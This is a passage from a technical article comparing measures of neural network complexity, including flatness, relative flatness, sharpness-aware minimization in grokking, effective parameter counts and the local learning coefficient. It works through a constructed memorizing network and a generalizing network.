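With d = 20 and r = 1, this is 22 for both networks. Harwani proved that the tie holds no matter how many coordinates, C, the generalizing network uses. In this construction, the trace therefore does not favor either solution.

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian depends on how the examples share neurons. In the memorizing network, each example has its own neuron, so the gradients for different examples involve different parameters and are orthogonal. The Hessian then has 1,000 nonzero eigenvalues, all equal to 22/1,000 = 0.022.

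In the generalizing network, each of the four neurons fires on about 250 of the 1,000 examples, or a quarter of the data. The gradients of those examples agree in the output weight, the bias and the two relevant input weights, which together have squared length r² + 3/r², or 4 at r = 1. The derivatives for the other 18 input weights are ±1, with signs that vary from one example to the next. Each neuron therefore has one eigenvalue of about 4/4 = 1 and 18 of about 1/4. The eigenvalues for all four neurons sum to 4 × (1 + 18/4) = 22, which matches the trace. In an actual sample of 1,000 examples, these eigenvalues shift slightly.

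By this measure, the memorizing network is about 45 times flatter. Its largest eigenvalue is the lowest possible for any network with the same trace on this training set. The Hessian is an average of 1,000 rank-one matrices, so at most 1,000 eigenvalues are nonzero, and if they add up to 22, the largest is at least 0.022. The memorizing network reaches this minimum because its examples share no neurons. The other network generalizes because its examples do share neurons, which also concentrates the curvature in fewer directions.

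The lookup table at C = 20 is another counterexample. Each training example also has its own neuron in this table, so its training Hessian has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the memorizing network's, yet the table is right on every input. Any measure that uses only those eigenvalues therefore gives both the same value.

### The rescaling objection

Changing r does not change the function, and the best-known objection to flatness rests on this fact. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed that multiplying the weights of one layer of a ReLU network by α and dividing those of the next layer by α leaves the function the same. The curvature with respect to the first layer's weights falls by a factor of α², while that with respect to the next layer's weights rises by α². A suitable α can therefore make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large.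 The trace grows with it, since at a minimum the trace is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue. So for every minimum that generalizes well, there is an arbitrarily sharp one that generalizes equally well.

Measuring volume directly has the same problem. Dinh and colleagues proved that, in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the connected region in which the loss stays within ε of a minimum has infinite volume, provided neither layer's weights are all zero. The region extends without limit along the rescaled versions of the network, so all such minima are equally flat by this measure.

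In the worked pair, r plays the role of α:

| Scale | Trace, memorizing | Trace, generalizing | h_max, memorizing | h_max, generalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 2.1 | 75 |
| r = 1 | 22 | 22 | 0.022 | 1.0 |
| r = 2.14 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 0.009 | 1.3 |
| r = 10 | 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 25 |
| Each network at its lowest-norm r | 410 | 37 | 0.41 | 1.4 |

The trace is smallest at r = 2.14, where it is about 9.2, and grows without bound on either side. Measured by the largest eigenvalue, the memorizing network is flatter than the generalizing one whenever both have the same r, but a memorizing network at r = 0.1 is sharper than a generalizing one at r = 1.

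The last row qualifies Harwani's tie. At the lowest-norm scales, which weight decay selects, the generalizing network's trace is 11 times lower than the memorizing network's. Someone who measured the trace after training with weight decay would find that flatness tracks generalization, although the difference in trace comes entirely from r.

Dinh and colleagues concluded that flatness has no definite meaning until one specifies the parametrization. They did not dispute that, among the minima that standard training finds, the flatter ones had tended to generalize better. If training selects a scale, the arbitrary rescalings never occur in practice, and flatness can still be a useful predictor within one training procedure. But a complexity measure for comparing solutions should not depend on which of the weight settings that compute the same function the optimizer happened to reach. The local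 learning coefficient is unaffected by such rescaling.

### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, proposed a measure that compensates for scale. They select one layer and write the network as g(wφ(x)), where φ(x) is the vector of features entering the layer, w is the layer's weight matrix and g is the rest of the network. Relative flatness is

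κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_s'⟩ · Tr(H_ss'),

where the sum runs over all pairs of rows of w, and H_ss' contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to rows s and s'. If w has a single row, κ is simply the squared norm of the weights times the trace of their Hessian. Multiplying the layer by α and dividing another by α changes the two factors in opposite ways, so κ stays the same. Despite its name, a low κ means a flat solution.

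The theoretical argument starts from the fact that changing the features from φ to φ + Aφ, for any matrix A, has the same effect on the output as changing the weights from w to w + wA. If relative changes to the weights barely raise the loss, the corresponding changes to the features therefore barely raise it either. If the test inputs have features close to those of the training inputs, and the correct label does not change over these small distances, the test loss should be close to the training loss. For random feature changes of relative size δ, the average rise in loss is at most about δ²κ/(2m), where m is the number of features.

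This argument explicitly assumes that the training features are representative of the data and that labels are locally constant around them. In a synthetic experiment, Petzka and colleagues reduced the separation between the classes until labels were no longer locally constant, and the correlation between κ and generalization disappeared. Across 110 minima of a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, κ correlated more strongly with the gap between test and training loss than the trace, the parameter norm or two other measures did. Their general bound is weak, though, because it shrinks with the number of examples n only as n^(−2/(4+m)), where m is the number of features. With 64 features, ten times as much data tightens it by only 6 or 7%.

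On the worked pair, κ gives the expected ranking. For the output layer, the trace factor is r² in both networks. The squared norm of the output weights is 1,000/r² in the memorizing network and 4/r² in the generalizing one. Multiplying the two cancels r², so κ equals the number of working neurons, 1,000 and 4. For the input weights, the same calculation gives 400 and 40.

The difference comes entirely from the norm factor, because each layer's curvature factor is the same in both networks. Petzka and colleagues show that in linear regression with squared loss, κ reduces to a constant times the squared norm. The success of relative flatness therefore isn't clear evidence that curvature itself matters. The theory also doesn't cover the memorizing network, because it assumes that inputs with the same features have the same label. The memorizing network gives every unseen input all-zero features,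 whether its label is +1 or −1.

### Training networks away from flat solutions

*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) used relative flatness to study grokking and compared it with neural collapse, in which the features of each class cluster tightly around their mean and the class means are equally far apart. Relative flatness and neural collapse both often appear late in training in networks that generalize well.

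They first trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps, with weight decay and half of the examples held out. The clustering measure began to fall while the network was still memorizing, but relative flatness stayed high until generalization began and then dropped sharply. Because a common cause could explain this timing, they also intervened on each property. A penalty on clustering suppressed neural collapse in an image classifier on CIFAR-10 but left validation accuracy and κ essentially unchanged.

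To test flatness, Han and colleagues rewarded sharp solutions by subtracting a multiple of κ from the loss. They did this for image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, and for two small language models, TinyBERT and DistilGPT2, on SST-5, a task of rating the sentiment of sentences on a five-level scale. Training accuracy still approached 100%.

| Task | Validation accuracy, normal training | Validation accuracy with reward for sharpness |
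|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% |
| ImageNet-100 | 42–43% | 38% |
| SST-5, TinyBERT | 44% | 38% |
| SST-5, DistilGPT2 | 45% | 37% |

When they removed the reward partway through training, validation accuracy rose to about the normal level and κ fell (from about 2,210 to 1.9 on CIFAR-10). They interpret this as induced delayed generalization and conclude that flatness may be necessary for generalization.

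The drop in accuracy is consistent across tasks, but its cause is less clear. Han and colleagues computed κ on one example as ‖W‖²·(1 − Σp_c²)·‖φ‖², where W contains the weights of the final classifier and p_c is the predicted probability of class c. To keep training stable, they fixed ‖φ‖ at 1 and capped ‖W‖, at 50 for CIFAR-10. With ten classes, the middle factor is at most 0.9, when all classes are equally likely, so κ can be at most 2,500 × 0.9 = 2,250, only slightly above the measured value. On ImageNet-100, where the cap was 150, the limit is 22,275 and the measured κ was 22,213. The sharp networks therefore had classifier weights at the cap and almost uniform probabilities, which Han and colleagues softened for this calculation. The experiment shows that forcing a network to be very unconfident with large weights harms accuracy, but the effect of sharpness in general may be different.

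Two other changes could each have contributed to the recovery in accuracy. When Han and colleagues removed the reward in the image experiments, they also tried to help the networks leave the sharp region by raising the learning rate, to ten times its previous value on CIFAR-10, and introducing weight decay.

Some of their own results also count against the claim that flatness is necessary for generalization. With a weaker reward on CIFAR-10, κ stayed high but validation accuracy was only slightly below normal. With a lower cap on the weights, κ was also high and validation accuracy was about 75%. Even the 60% in the main experiment is far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the sharp network had learned much that applies to new images. The evidence supports the weaker claim that extreme values of κ go with worse generalization.

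### Training networks towards flat solutions

Harwani ran the opposite intervention with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that minimizes the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current parameters. Finding that loss exactly would take a lot of computation, so at each step SAM approximates it by moving the parameters a distance ρ uphill along the gradient. It then computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original parameters. A larger ρ is supposed to enforce flatness over a wider area, until the approximation becomes inaccurate.

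The task was addition modulo 97 or 113, with 30% of the pairs used for training. Harwani trained one-layer and two-layer transformers on each modulus with SAM alone, weight decay alone, both, and neither, using five random seeds and nine values of ρ from 0.01 to 1.25. A run counted as generalizing once both training and validation accuracy exceeded 99%.

The 180 runs with SAM alone ended at the flattest solutions on average, but none of them generalized. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% generalized. For example, in the one-layer network with modulus 113, SAM alone at ρ = 1.25 ended at an average h_max of 0.000013 and a validation accuracy of 42%. Weight decay alone ended at an h_max of 0.055, about 4,000 times higher, with near-perfect accuracy.

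Han and colleagues left open whether flatness is sufficient for generalization, and these flat, non-generalizing runs show that it is not. The runs that were sharp and still generalized bear on whether it is necessary. With SAM and weight decay together at ρ = 1.25, the same one-layer network reached nearly 100% validation accuracy in all five runs, with an average h_max of 66 and an average κ of about 14,300. With SAM alone at the same ρ, κ was 0.11. The values for the sharp runs vary widely between seeds, but their averages are hard to reconcile with the idea that generalization requires low κ.

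Confidence also affects this comparison, because the curvature of cross-entropy loss shrinks as the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1. Without weight decay the logits keep growing, so a memorizing network can become very flat just by becoming more confident. The one-layer models support this explanation, since their runs with no regularization also ended flatter than the runs with weight decay alone. The SAM runs therefore show that low measured curvature doesn't produce generalization, but not what would happen if a network became flatter while its confidence stayed the same.

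Harwani makes a similar criticism of relative flatness. Although κ stays the same when one layer's scale compensates for another's, it changes if the classifier becomes more confident without changing any decision. Suppose a ten-class network gives the right class a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest equally among the other nine. Doubling the classifier's weights, with no biases, raises the probability of the right class to 0.9986. The factor ‖W‖² grows fourfold, but 1 − Σp_c² falls by a factor of 69, so κ drops about 17-fold while the predicted class stays the same. Similarly, Han and colleagues prove that under complete neural collapse, their bound on κ goes to zero as the classifier's weights grow. A drop in κ during grokking could therefore partly reflect rising confidence.

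### Why SAM speeds up grokking

SAM did speed up generalization when Harwani combined it with weight decay. In the one-layer network with modulus 97, the time to generalize fell from about 11,200 epochs to 2,800 at ρ = 1, a speed-up of 4. At ρ = 1.25 the speed-up was only 2.5, which Harwani attributes to the approximation failing. The best speed-up was 3.4 for the other one-layer task, and 1.6 and 2.0 for the two-layer networks. SAM computes two gradients per step, so training for a quarter of the epochs takes roughly half the computation. Harwani found similar patterns in image and text classification, where the networks also generalize under standard training.

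The proposed explanation is that SAM makes memorizing solutions unstable. At a small displacement w from a minimum, in a direction of curvature h, the gradient is hw. SAM first moves uphill to (1 + γh)w, where γ grows with ρ, and the gradient there is h(1 + γh)w. SAM therefore behaves like gradient descent on a loss with the higher curvature h(1 + γh). Gradient descent with step size η is stable only if the curvature is below 2/η, so SAM is stable only if h(1 + γh) is below 2/η. For any η and any positive γ, SAM therefore leaves minima in some range of curvatures where gradient descent would stay.

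With η = 1 and γ = 10, for example, the limits are 2 for gradient descent and 0.4 for SAM. At r = 1, the memorizing network has a largest eigenvalue of 0.022 and is stable under both. Weight decay then lowers r to about 0.23, which raises the eigenvalue to 0.41. The network would still be stable under gradient descent but not under SAM. In Harwani's account, weight decay selects the generalizing solution, and SAM only shortens the time the network spends at the memorizing one.

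However, the theorem covers the stability of only the memorizing network. The generalizing network has an eigenvalue of about 1 at r = 1 and 1.4 at its lowest-norm scale, so SAM would leave it too under these settings. For any C, its largest eigenvalue is at least as large as the memorizing network's at equal r, because of the lower limit of 22/1,000 and its equivalents at other scales. Any SAM setting that destabilizes the memorizing network therefore also destabilizes the generalizing one. The argument can explain why training leaves a memorizing solution sooner, but in this model it can't explain why training then settles at a generalizing one.

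The sharpness of the final solutions doesn't clearly support the explanation either. In the one-layer experiments, SAM with weight decay ended at sharper solutions on average than weight decay alone for 17 of the 18 combinations of modulus and ρ, even though it was faster in all 18. In the two-layer networks, it ended at much flatter solutions. Measuring curvature during the memorizing phase would be a better test, since that is when the instability should act.

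Harwani restricts the theory to the simple model, assuming squared loss and a quadratic approximation to SAM. The stability limits may not apply to cross-entropy, attention layers, normalization or training on small batches. The claim that flatness alone does not cause generalization rests on the modular arithmetic tasks, because Harwani could not separate the effect of weight decay from other possible causes in the image and text tasks.

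## Effective parameter count

The trace of the Hessian adds up the curvature in all directions, while the largest eigenvalue gives the curvature in only the most curved direction. An effective parameter count uses the same eigenvalues to measure how many directions have enough curvature to matter. Suppose a model's output is the sum of its 100 parameters. The data can determine the sum but not the individual parameters, so the effective count is one. A second family of counts is based on how strongly each prediction depends on the training labels, and does not use the Hessian.

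### MacKay's count

MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, presented the count as part of a method for fitting smooth curves to noisy data, which he credits to Gull and Skilling. If h_i is the Hessian's eigenvalue in direction i, the count is

γ = Σ n·h_i / (n·h_i + α).

Here α is the prior precision, which is 1/s² for a Gaussian prior with variance s². It is n times the weight decay strength, which was also written as α earlier.

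Each term measures how tightly the data constrain a direction, n·h_i, relative to the prior, α. The term is 0.5 when the two are equal and 0.99 when n·h_i is 99 times α, in which case the data determine the direction almost completely. A direction without curvature contributes zero and no direction contributes more than one, so γ lies between zero and the total number of parameters, k.

In the linear models that MacKay studied, the prior pulls each parameter towards zero, so the most probable value in direction i is the same fraction, n·h_i/(n·h_i + α), of the value that fits the data best. The count also measures how much noise a model absorbs, since each well-determined parameter typically fits one unit of noise as well as signal. MacKay therefore estimates the noise level from N − γ degrees of freedom rather than N − k, where N is the number of data points.

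### Effective dimensionality in deep networks

In *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) applied this sum to deep networks and called it effective dimensionality. They proved that in a Bayesian linear model with k parameters and n < k examples, the posterior variance equals the prior variance in k − n directions, so the data can determine at most n parameters. For deep networks, they estimated effective dimensionality from the leading eigenvalues, because most of the others are close to zero.

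Maddox and colleagues mainly applied effective dimensionality to double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a network grows. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, at different widths on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Once the networks were wide enough to reach almost zero training loss, further width lowered both the effective dimensionality and the test loss. They also varied the width and depth of convolutional networks. Among those with low training loss, wide and shallow networks had high effective dimensionality and high test loss, while depth helped to lower both. They conclude that, of two models with the same training error, the one with the lower effective dimensionality is preferable. This is the switch condition at equal loss, with γ as the complexity term.

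Maddox and colleagues compare only networks with the same parametrization, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network changes the eigenvalues. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) raises a further objection. Linear regression without a penalty corresponds to letting α go to zero, which turns the count into the rank of the data matrix. The rank stays at n as the number of parameters grows beyond n, so it can't explain why test error then falls a second time. This does not contradict the ResNet18 result, because Maddox and colleagues kept α above zero, so their count depends on the sizes of the eigenvalues as well as on how many are nonzero.

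### Norm and curvature in one formula

The same eigenvalues and the same α appear in the Laplace approximation, which estimates the free energy by treating the posterior around a solution as a Gaussian. Let

M(θ) = n·L(θ) + α‖θ‖²/2,

and let θ* be the point near the solution where M is lowest. The Gaussian prior has density (α/2π)^(k/2)·exp(−α‖θ‖²/2), so the solution's posterior weight is (α/2π)^(k/2) times the integral of exp(−M) around θ*.

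The curvature of M in direction i is n·h_i + α, so the one-dimensional integral from earlier gives a factor √(2π/(n·h_i + α)) for each direction. The factors of 2π cancel against those in the prior, and what remains is exp(−M(θ*)) times the product of √(α/(n·h_i + α)) over all directions. Minus the logarithm of this is

n·L(θ*) + α‖θ*‖²/2 + ½ Σ log(1 + n·h_i/α).

MacKay calls the integral over all parameters the evidence. The formula approximates −log evidence if the posterior has a single peak, and it is exact for his linear models.

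MacKay's Occam factor combines the parameter norm and the curvature, which enter its logarithm as separate terms, so they are not strictly competing measures. The norm term measures how far the solution lies from the centre of the prior, and the curvature term measures how much of the prior's volume remains after conditioning on the data. One can picture the Occam factor as the fraction of equally sized submodels that remain plausible given the data. If one submodel in 1,000 remains, the penalty is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

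The curvature term differs from both the trace and the largest eigenvalue. Because it uses a logarithm, many moderately curved directions can add more to it than a few very sharply curved ones.

With fixed eigenvalues, this term grows at a rate of γ/2 with respect to log n, where γ is MacKay's effective parameter count. The quadratic approximation fails for models with many degenerate directions, where twice the local learning coefficient, 2λ, replaces the parameter count.

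### The counts of the worked pair

In the base case with r = 1, the memorizing network's Hessian has 1,000 nonzero eigenvalues of 0.022. Multiplying by n = 1,000 gives 22 in each direction, so at α = 1 each contributes 22/23 and the count is about 957. The generalizing network has four directions with n·h ≈ 1,000 and 72 with n·h ≈ 250, which gives a count of about 76. The silent neurons add nothing. The curvature terms are

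- memorizing: ½ × 1,000 × log 23 ≈ 1,568 nats
- generalizing: ½ × (4 × log 1,001 + 72 × log 251) ≈ 213 nats.

Both the counts and the curvature terms depend strongly on the prior precision:

| α | Count, memorizing | Count, generalizing | Curvature term, memorizing (nats) | Curvature term, generalizing (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 76 | 3,848 | 388 |
| 1 | 957 | 76 | 1,568 | 213 |
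| 100 | 180 | 55 | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 21.5 | 16.4 | 10.9 | 9.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When α is small, every nonzero eigenvalue contributes almost one, so the count is close to the rank of the Hessian. When α is large, each term is close to n·h_i/α, so the count is close to n·Tr H/α. The two networks have the same trace, so their counts are nearly equal when α is large.

Strong weight decay brings the two networks close to this tie. With 1,000 examples, a weight decay of 1, which is within the range of Kataria's grokking runs, corresponds roughly to α = 1,000. At that value the curvature terms differ by 1.5 nats, less than the 20 nats that the memorizing network gains by fitting ten flipped labels. Almost all of the difference in complexity then comes from the norm.

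At smaller α, the effective parameter count clearly ranks the memorizing network as more complex, even though that network looks flatter by its largest eigenvalue. Its curvature is spread evenly, which keeps the largest eigenvalue low but also gives the highest count possible for a given trace and number of examples.

The count is also less sensitive to the scale r than the norm or the trace is. At α = 1, the memorizing network's count is above 900 at every r and the generalizing network's never exceeds 76, so rescaling either network can't reverse their ranking.

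Most of the generalizing network's 76 directions are unrelated to its rule. Each of its four neurons has 19 determined directions, and 18 of them are weights on irrelevant inputs. The data fix these weights at zero, and MacKay's count includes them like any other determined parameter. Splitting the same rule over more neurons also raises the count. The rank is 144 when the network uses three coordinates and 272 when it uses four, and the complete lookup table has the same count as the memorizing network.

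Adding data widens the gap between the two networks. Each new example adds one determined direction to the memorizing network and about 1.6 nats to its curvature term at α = 1, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 examples adds 1,568 nats. The generalizing network's count of determined directions stays at 76, and its curvature term rises by only about 26 nats.

With the norm included, the total complexity penalty at α = 1 is about 192,600 nats for the memorizing network and 221 for the generalizing one. The norm accounts for more than 99% of the memorizing network's total but under 4% of the generalizing network's. With a weaker prior, below α ≈ 0.017, the difference in curvature exceeds the difference in norm.

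These figures only show relative sizes, because the constructed networks are not at posterior modes. The loss has zero gradient at these networks, but the prior still favors smaller parameters. This effect is large for the memorizing network at α = 1. Deleting one of its neurons adds 0.5 nats to n times the loss and subtracts 191 from the norm term, so the posterior has no peak at this network.

The formula also counts only one ordering of the neurons. MacKay notes that one should multiply the evidence by the number of equivalent relabelings. The memorizing network's 1,000 distinct neurons have 1,000! orderings, which add about 5,912 nats to its log evidence, whereas the ways of placing four working neurons among 1,000 positions add only 28. This correction favours the memorizing network and is larger than the curvature gap of 1,355 nats, though much smaller than the norm gap. The approximation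 also gives the silent neurons the whole volume of the prior, even though a large enough change in their parameters would make them fire, so it overstates the evidence for the generalizing network.

### Counting by dependence on labels

The second family of counts comes from the statistics of smoothers, which are models whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels:

f(x) = Σ s_i(x)·y_i.

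Curth and colleagues define the effective number of parameters on a set of inputs as n times the average of Σ s_i(x)² over that set. If the labels contain independent noise of variance σ² and the weights s_i(x) are fixed, the variance of a prediction is σ²·Σ s_i(x)². A higher count therefore means that the predictions average out less of the label noise.

For example, a method that averages the labels of the ten nearest training examples gives each a weight of 0.1. The squared weights add up to 0.1, so with 1,000 training examples the count is 100. Using only the nearest example gives a count of 1,000. In ordinary linear regression with fewer parameters than examples, the count on the training inputs equals the number of parameters, and MacKay's count approaches the same value as α goes to zero.

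The choice of inputs matters most for models that fit their training data perfectly. In a linear smoother, the weights don't depend on the labels. To reproduce every possible set of training labels, the smoother must give each training example's own label weight one and all other labels weight zero when predicting on that example. Every such model therefore has a count of n on the training inputs. At a new input, the model can average over many labels, so two such models can have very different counts on test inputs.

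Curth and colleagues showed the difference on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with 10,000 training examples. They repeated earlier double descent experiments with decision trees, boosted trees and linear regression on random features. In the regression experiment, once there were more features than examples, the count on training inputs stayed at n while the count on test inputs fell as they added features. When they plotted test error against the count on test inputs, all three experiments produced the usual U-shaped curve instead of double descent.

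The worked pair shows why a low count on test inputs needs careful interpretation. Suppose each output weight is the average label of the training examples on which the neuron fires, with r = 1. A memorizing neuron copies one label, so the count on the training inputs is 1,000. A generalizing neuron averages about 250 labels, so the count is 1,000/250 = 4. The generalizing network can still fit the data perfectly because all 250 labels are the same, and the way the examples are grouped already reflects the rule.

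On test inputs, the generalizing network still has a count of 4. The memorizing network outputs zero on these inputs regardless of the training labels, so its count is zero. The test-input count therefore ranks the memorizing network as simpler, even though its predictions are useless.

The generalizing network's count is 4 here but 76 under MacKay's definition. This calculation takes the hidden neurons as given, so it leaves out the 72 directions in which the data constrain the irrelevant weights to zero.

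### Effective parameters during grokking

A neural network is not usually written as a smoother. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, recover approximate weights by following the training run. For a small update Δθ, the prediction at x changes by approximately the gradient of f(x) times Δθ. With squared loss, plain gradient descent makes Δθ a linear function of the differences between the labels and the current predictions. If those predictions are already weighted sums of the labels plus a part that comes from the initialization, so are the updated ones. Applying this from the first step to the last gives

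f(x) ≈ Σ s_i(x)·y_i + c(x),

where c(x) contains the influence of the initial network. Similar formulas cover momentum, weight decay and AdamW. The weights s_i can themselves depend on the labels, because the labels affect the gradients along the way.

The approximation is accurate only when training steps are small. Jeffares and colleagues tested it on a three-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 MNIST images to distinguish the digits 3 and 5. At small learning rates, the error was negligible and orders of magnitude smaller than that of a single linear approximation around the initial parameters. The method takes a lot of computation because it requires the gradient for every training and test example at every step.

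Jeffares and colleagues then repeated two grokking experiments that had led to opposite conclusions about the parameter norm. The first came from Kumar and colleagues, who observed grokking while the norm grew. A network with 500 hidden units learned a quadratic function of 100 inputs from 550 examples, by gradient descent on the full training set and without weight decay. The second was the digit task, with initial weights six times their usual size, AdamW and a weight decay of 0.1. Grokking in the original version of that experiment had been attributed to weight decay shrinking the norm. Jeffares and colleagues ran both experiments for 100,000 steps, with five random seeds for the first and four for the second.

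In both experiments, the counts on training and test inputs diverged as test error kept falling after the network had fitted its training data, and the count on test inputs ended lower. The same pattern therefore accompanied grokking whether the norm was rising or falling.

Experiments that varied the delay before generalization gave further support. In the regression task, a parameter ε determines how well the network's activation function suits the quadratic target. Raising ε from 0.2 to 0.5 shortened the delay, and the gap between the counts appeared earlier. With ε = 0.05, test error rose before it fell, and the count on test inputs was at first higher than the count on training inputs, then dropped below it. In the digit task, larger initial weights delayed both generalization and the gap.

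This shows that the gap is closely associated with generalization, but not that it causes it, since each intervention changed the whole course of learning. The count on test inputs requires no test labels, so one can monitor it without knowing the test error, but it does not predict when the gap will open. Grokking was also less pronounced in the digit experiment than in the original, because Jeffares and colleagues had to lower the learning rate tenfold to keep the approximation accurate, and the network then took longer to fit its training data. Both experiments used squared loss and a single output, unlike the modular arithmetic tasks that provide most of the evidence on the norm.

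With initial weights of the usual size, the digit network generalized after about 100 steps instead of 100,000, and its effective parameter counts were far lower on both training and test inputs. Using a sigmoid function to keep the output within the range of the labels lowered them further. Jeffares and colleagues explain that very large initial weights produce very large initial predictions, which training must then correct using the labels. A better starting point leaves less to learn from the data. Two runs that end at the same parameters can therefore have different counts, because the count depends on the training run as well as the finished network, while the norm and the Hessian depend only on the final parameters.

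## The local learning coefficient

The Hessian-based measures all approximate the loss around a solution by a quadratic function. In a neural network that approximation can fail, because the loss is exactly flat in some directions and rises more slowly than any quadratic in others. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, is instead based directly on the volume of good parameter settings. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025) defined it for individual solutions, building on the learning coefficient that Sumio Watanabe had defined for a whole model. Watanabe's coefficient is part of singular learning theory, his Bayesian theory of models in which many parameter settings compute the same function.

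### Volume scaling

Take a solution θ* at a local minimum of the loss, and a small ball around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings in the ball whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a positive whole number. If m = 1, the logarithm drops out and λ is the exponent of a plain power law. Halving a small tolerance ε then shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify the smaller set. Solutions with a lower λ are simpler in this sense.

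Two losses with a single parameter w show how λ differs from curvature. The loss w² is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/2), an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For the loss w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. When ε falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, the first interval shrinks from 0.02 to 0.0002, and the second only from 0.2 to 0.02.

The second derivative of w² is 2 everywhere, while that of w⁴ is 12w², which is zero at the minimum. It is also zero for a parameter with no effect on the loss, so the Hessian at the minimum is the same for a parameter that the data constrain weakly and one that they do not constrain at all. MacKay's count is zero for both. Twice the LLC, which plays the role of a parameter count, is 1/2 for w⁴ and 0 for the parameter with no effect, because the volume of good settings for that parameter does not shrink as the allowed loss falls.

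If the loss rises quadratically in k directions and is flat in the rest, V(ε) is proportional to ε^(k/2), so λ = k/2. A loss that depends on a product of parameters can behave differently. For example, w₁²w₂² is zero along both axes and has a zero Hessian at the origin. In the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the area of good settings is 4ε^(1/2)·(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Networks contain such products because a neuron's effect on the output depends on its input weights multiplied by its output weight. If both are zero at a solution, the Hessian does not capture their joint effect on the loss.

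### The free energy formula

With n examples, the posterior is concentrated on settings whose excess loss is below about 1/n, because such settings lose less than one nat over the whole dataset. Their volume is V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) when m = 1, and minus its logarithm is λ log n plus a constant. Watanabe's formula for the free energy of a neighbourhood makes this precise:

F = n·L(θ*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

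For the loss w⁴ with a flat prior, the integral of exp(−nw⁴) is 1.81·n^(−1/4), so the complexity penalty is ¼ log n − 0.59. At n = 1,000, the λ log n term alone is 1.7 nats for w⁴ and 3.5 nats for w².

This is the penalty in the trade-off that Carroll and colleagues use. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting switch as the posterior jumping from one region of parameter space to another at a critical sample size. They extend the formula to reinforcement learning by replacing loss with regret (the shortfall from the best achievable return). They note that experiments have confirmed the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its connection to training by gradient descent remains a conjecture.

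The coefficient also determines the expected test error of predictions averaged over the posterior. In the same theory, this error is about λ/n nats per example, measured against the true distribution. For λ = 38 and n = 1,000, that is 0.038 nats. The result doesn't directly give the error of a single trained network.

The formula requires that the examples be independent draws from one distribution, that the prior density be positive at θ*, and that the log likelihood be an analytic function of the parameters, meaning that a power series describes it locally. Within its ball, θ* must minimize the population loss (the average loss over the whole distribution, not just the training set) and have the lowest λ among the equally good settings. All the best settings in the ball must also make the same predictions, and the log likelihood ratio must not vary too much compared with its mean. These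 last two requirements hold if some setting reproduces the true distribution, but Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable they are for real data.

The output of a ReLU network is not an analytic function of its parameters where a neuron switches on. This causes no difficulty in the worked pair, because every working neuron is at least r away from its threshold on every input, so the outputs are polynomials in the parameters near each network.

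### Invariance under reparametrization

Lau and colleagues proved that λ stays the same under any smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse, as long as each setting keeps its loss, so Dinh and colleagues' objection to flatness does not apply to λ. Such a change scales small volumes by factors between two positive constants. These factors can alter c but not the exponent. The result depends on taking the limit, because the volume at any fixed ε does change.

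Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network and changing r in the worked pair are both such changes of variables. But the theorem applies to two descriptions of the same neighbourhood, so it doesn't imply that two networks computing the same function have the same λ.

### The coefficients of the worked pair

We can compute both coefficients exactly for the training loss by choosing convenient coordinates. In the memorizing network, each of the 1,000 training outputs depends on its own neuron, and a small change to that neuron can move the output up or down. We can therefore use the 1,000 outputs as coordinates, alongside 21,000 others that don't affect the training loss. The loss is quadratic in the outputs, so λ = 1,000/2 = 500.

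In the generalizing network, the data determine 19 directions for each of the four working neurons, so the same method gives 76 coordinates and λ = 38.

The λ values, 500 and 38, are half the Hessian ranks of 1,000 and 76, and also half of MacKay's counts for a very weak prior. The pair has no direction in which the loss rises like w⁴, so it cannot show the advantage of λ over counting nonzero eigenvalues. It does show that λ stays the same at every r, whereas the norm, the trace and the largest eigenvalue all change with r.

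The complete lookup table also has λ = 500 on the training loss, because its Hessian has the same rank as the memorizing network's. On the population loss, the table has λ = 524,288, half the number of possible inputs, while the memorizing network still has 500. This ranking is the opposite of what we would expect if a lower λ meant better generalization.

Lau and colleagues make a related point with a model that has one parameter w between 0 and 1 and the output

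w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x),

where f₁ is a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ is a random lookup table. If f₁ is the truth, the best setting is w = 1, where the squared error rises quadratically and λ = 1/2. If f₂ is the truth, the best setting is w = 0. The error there rises like w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. The random table therefore has the lower coefficient, because this model happens to make it easy to implement.

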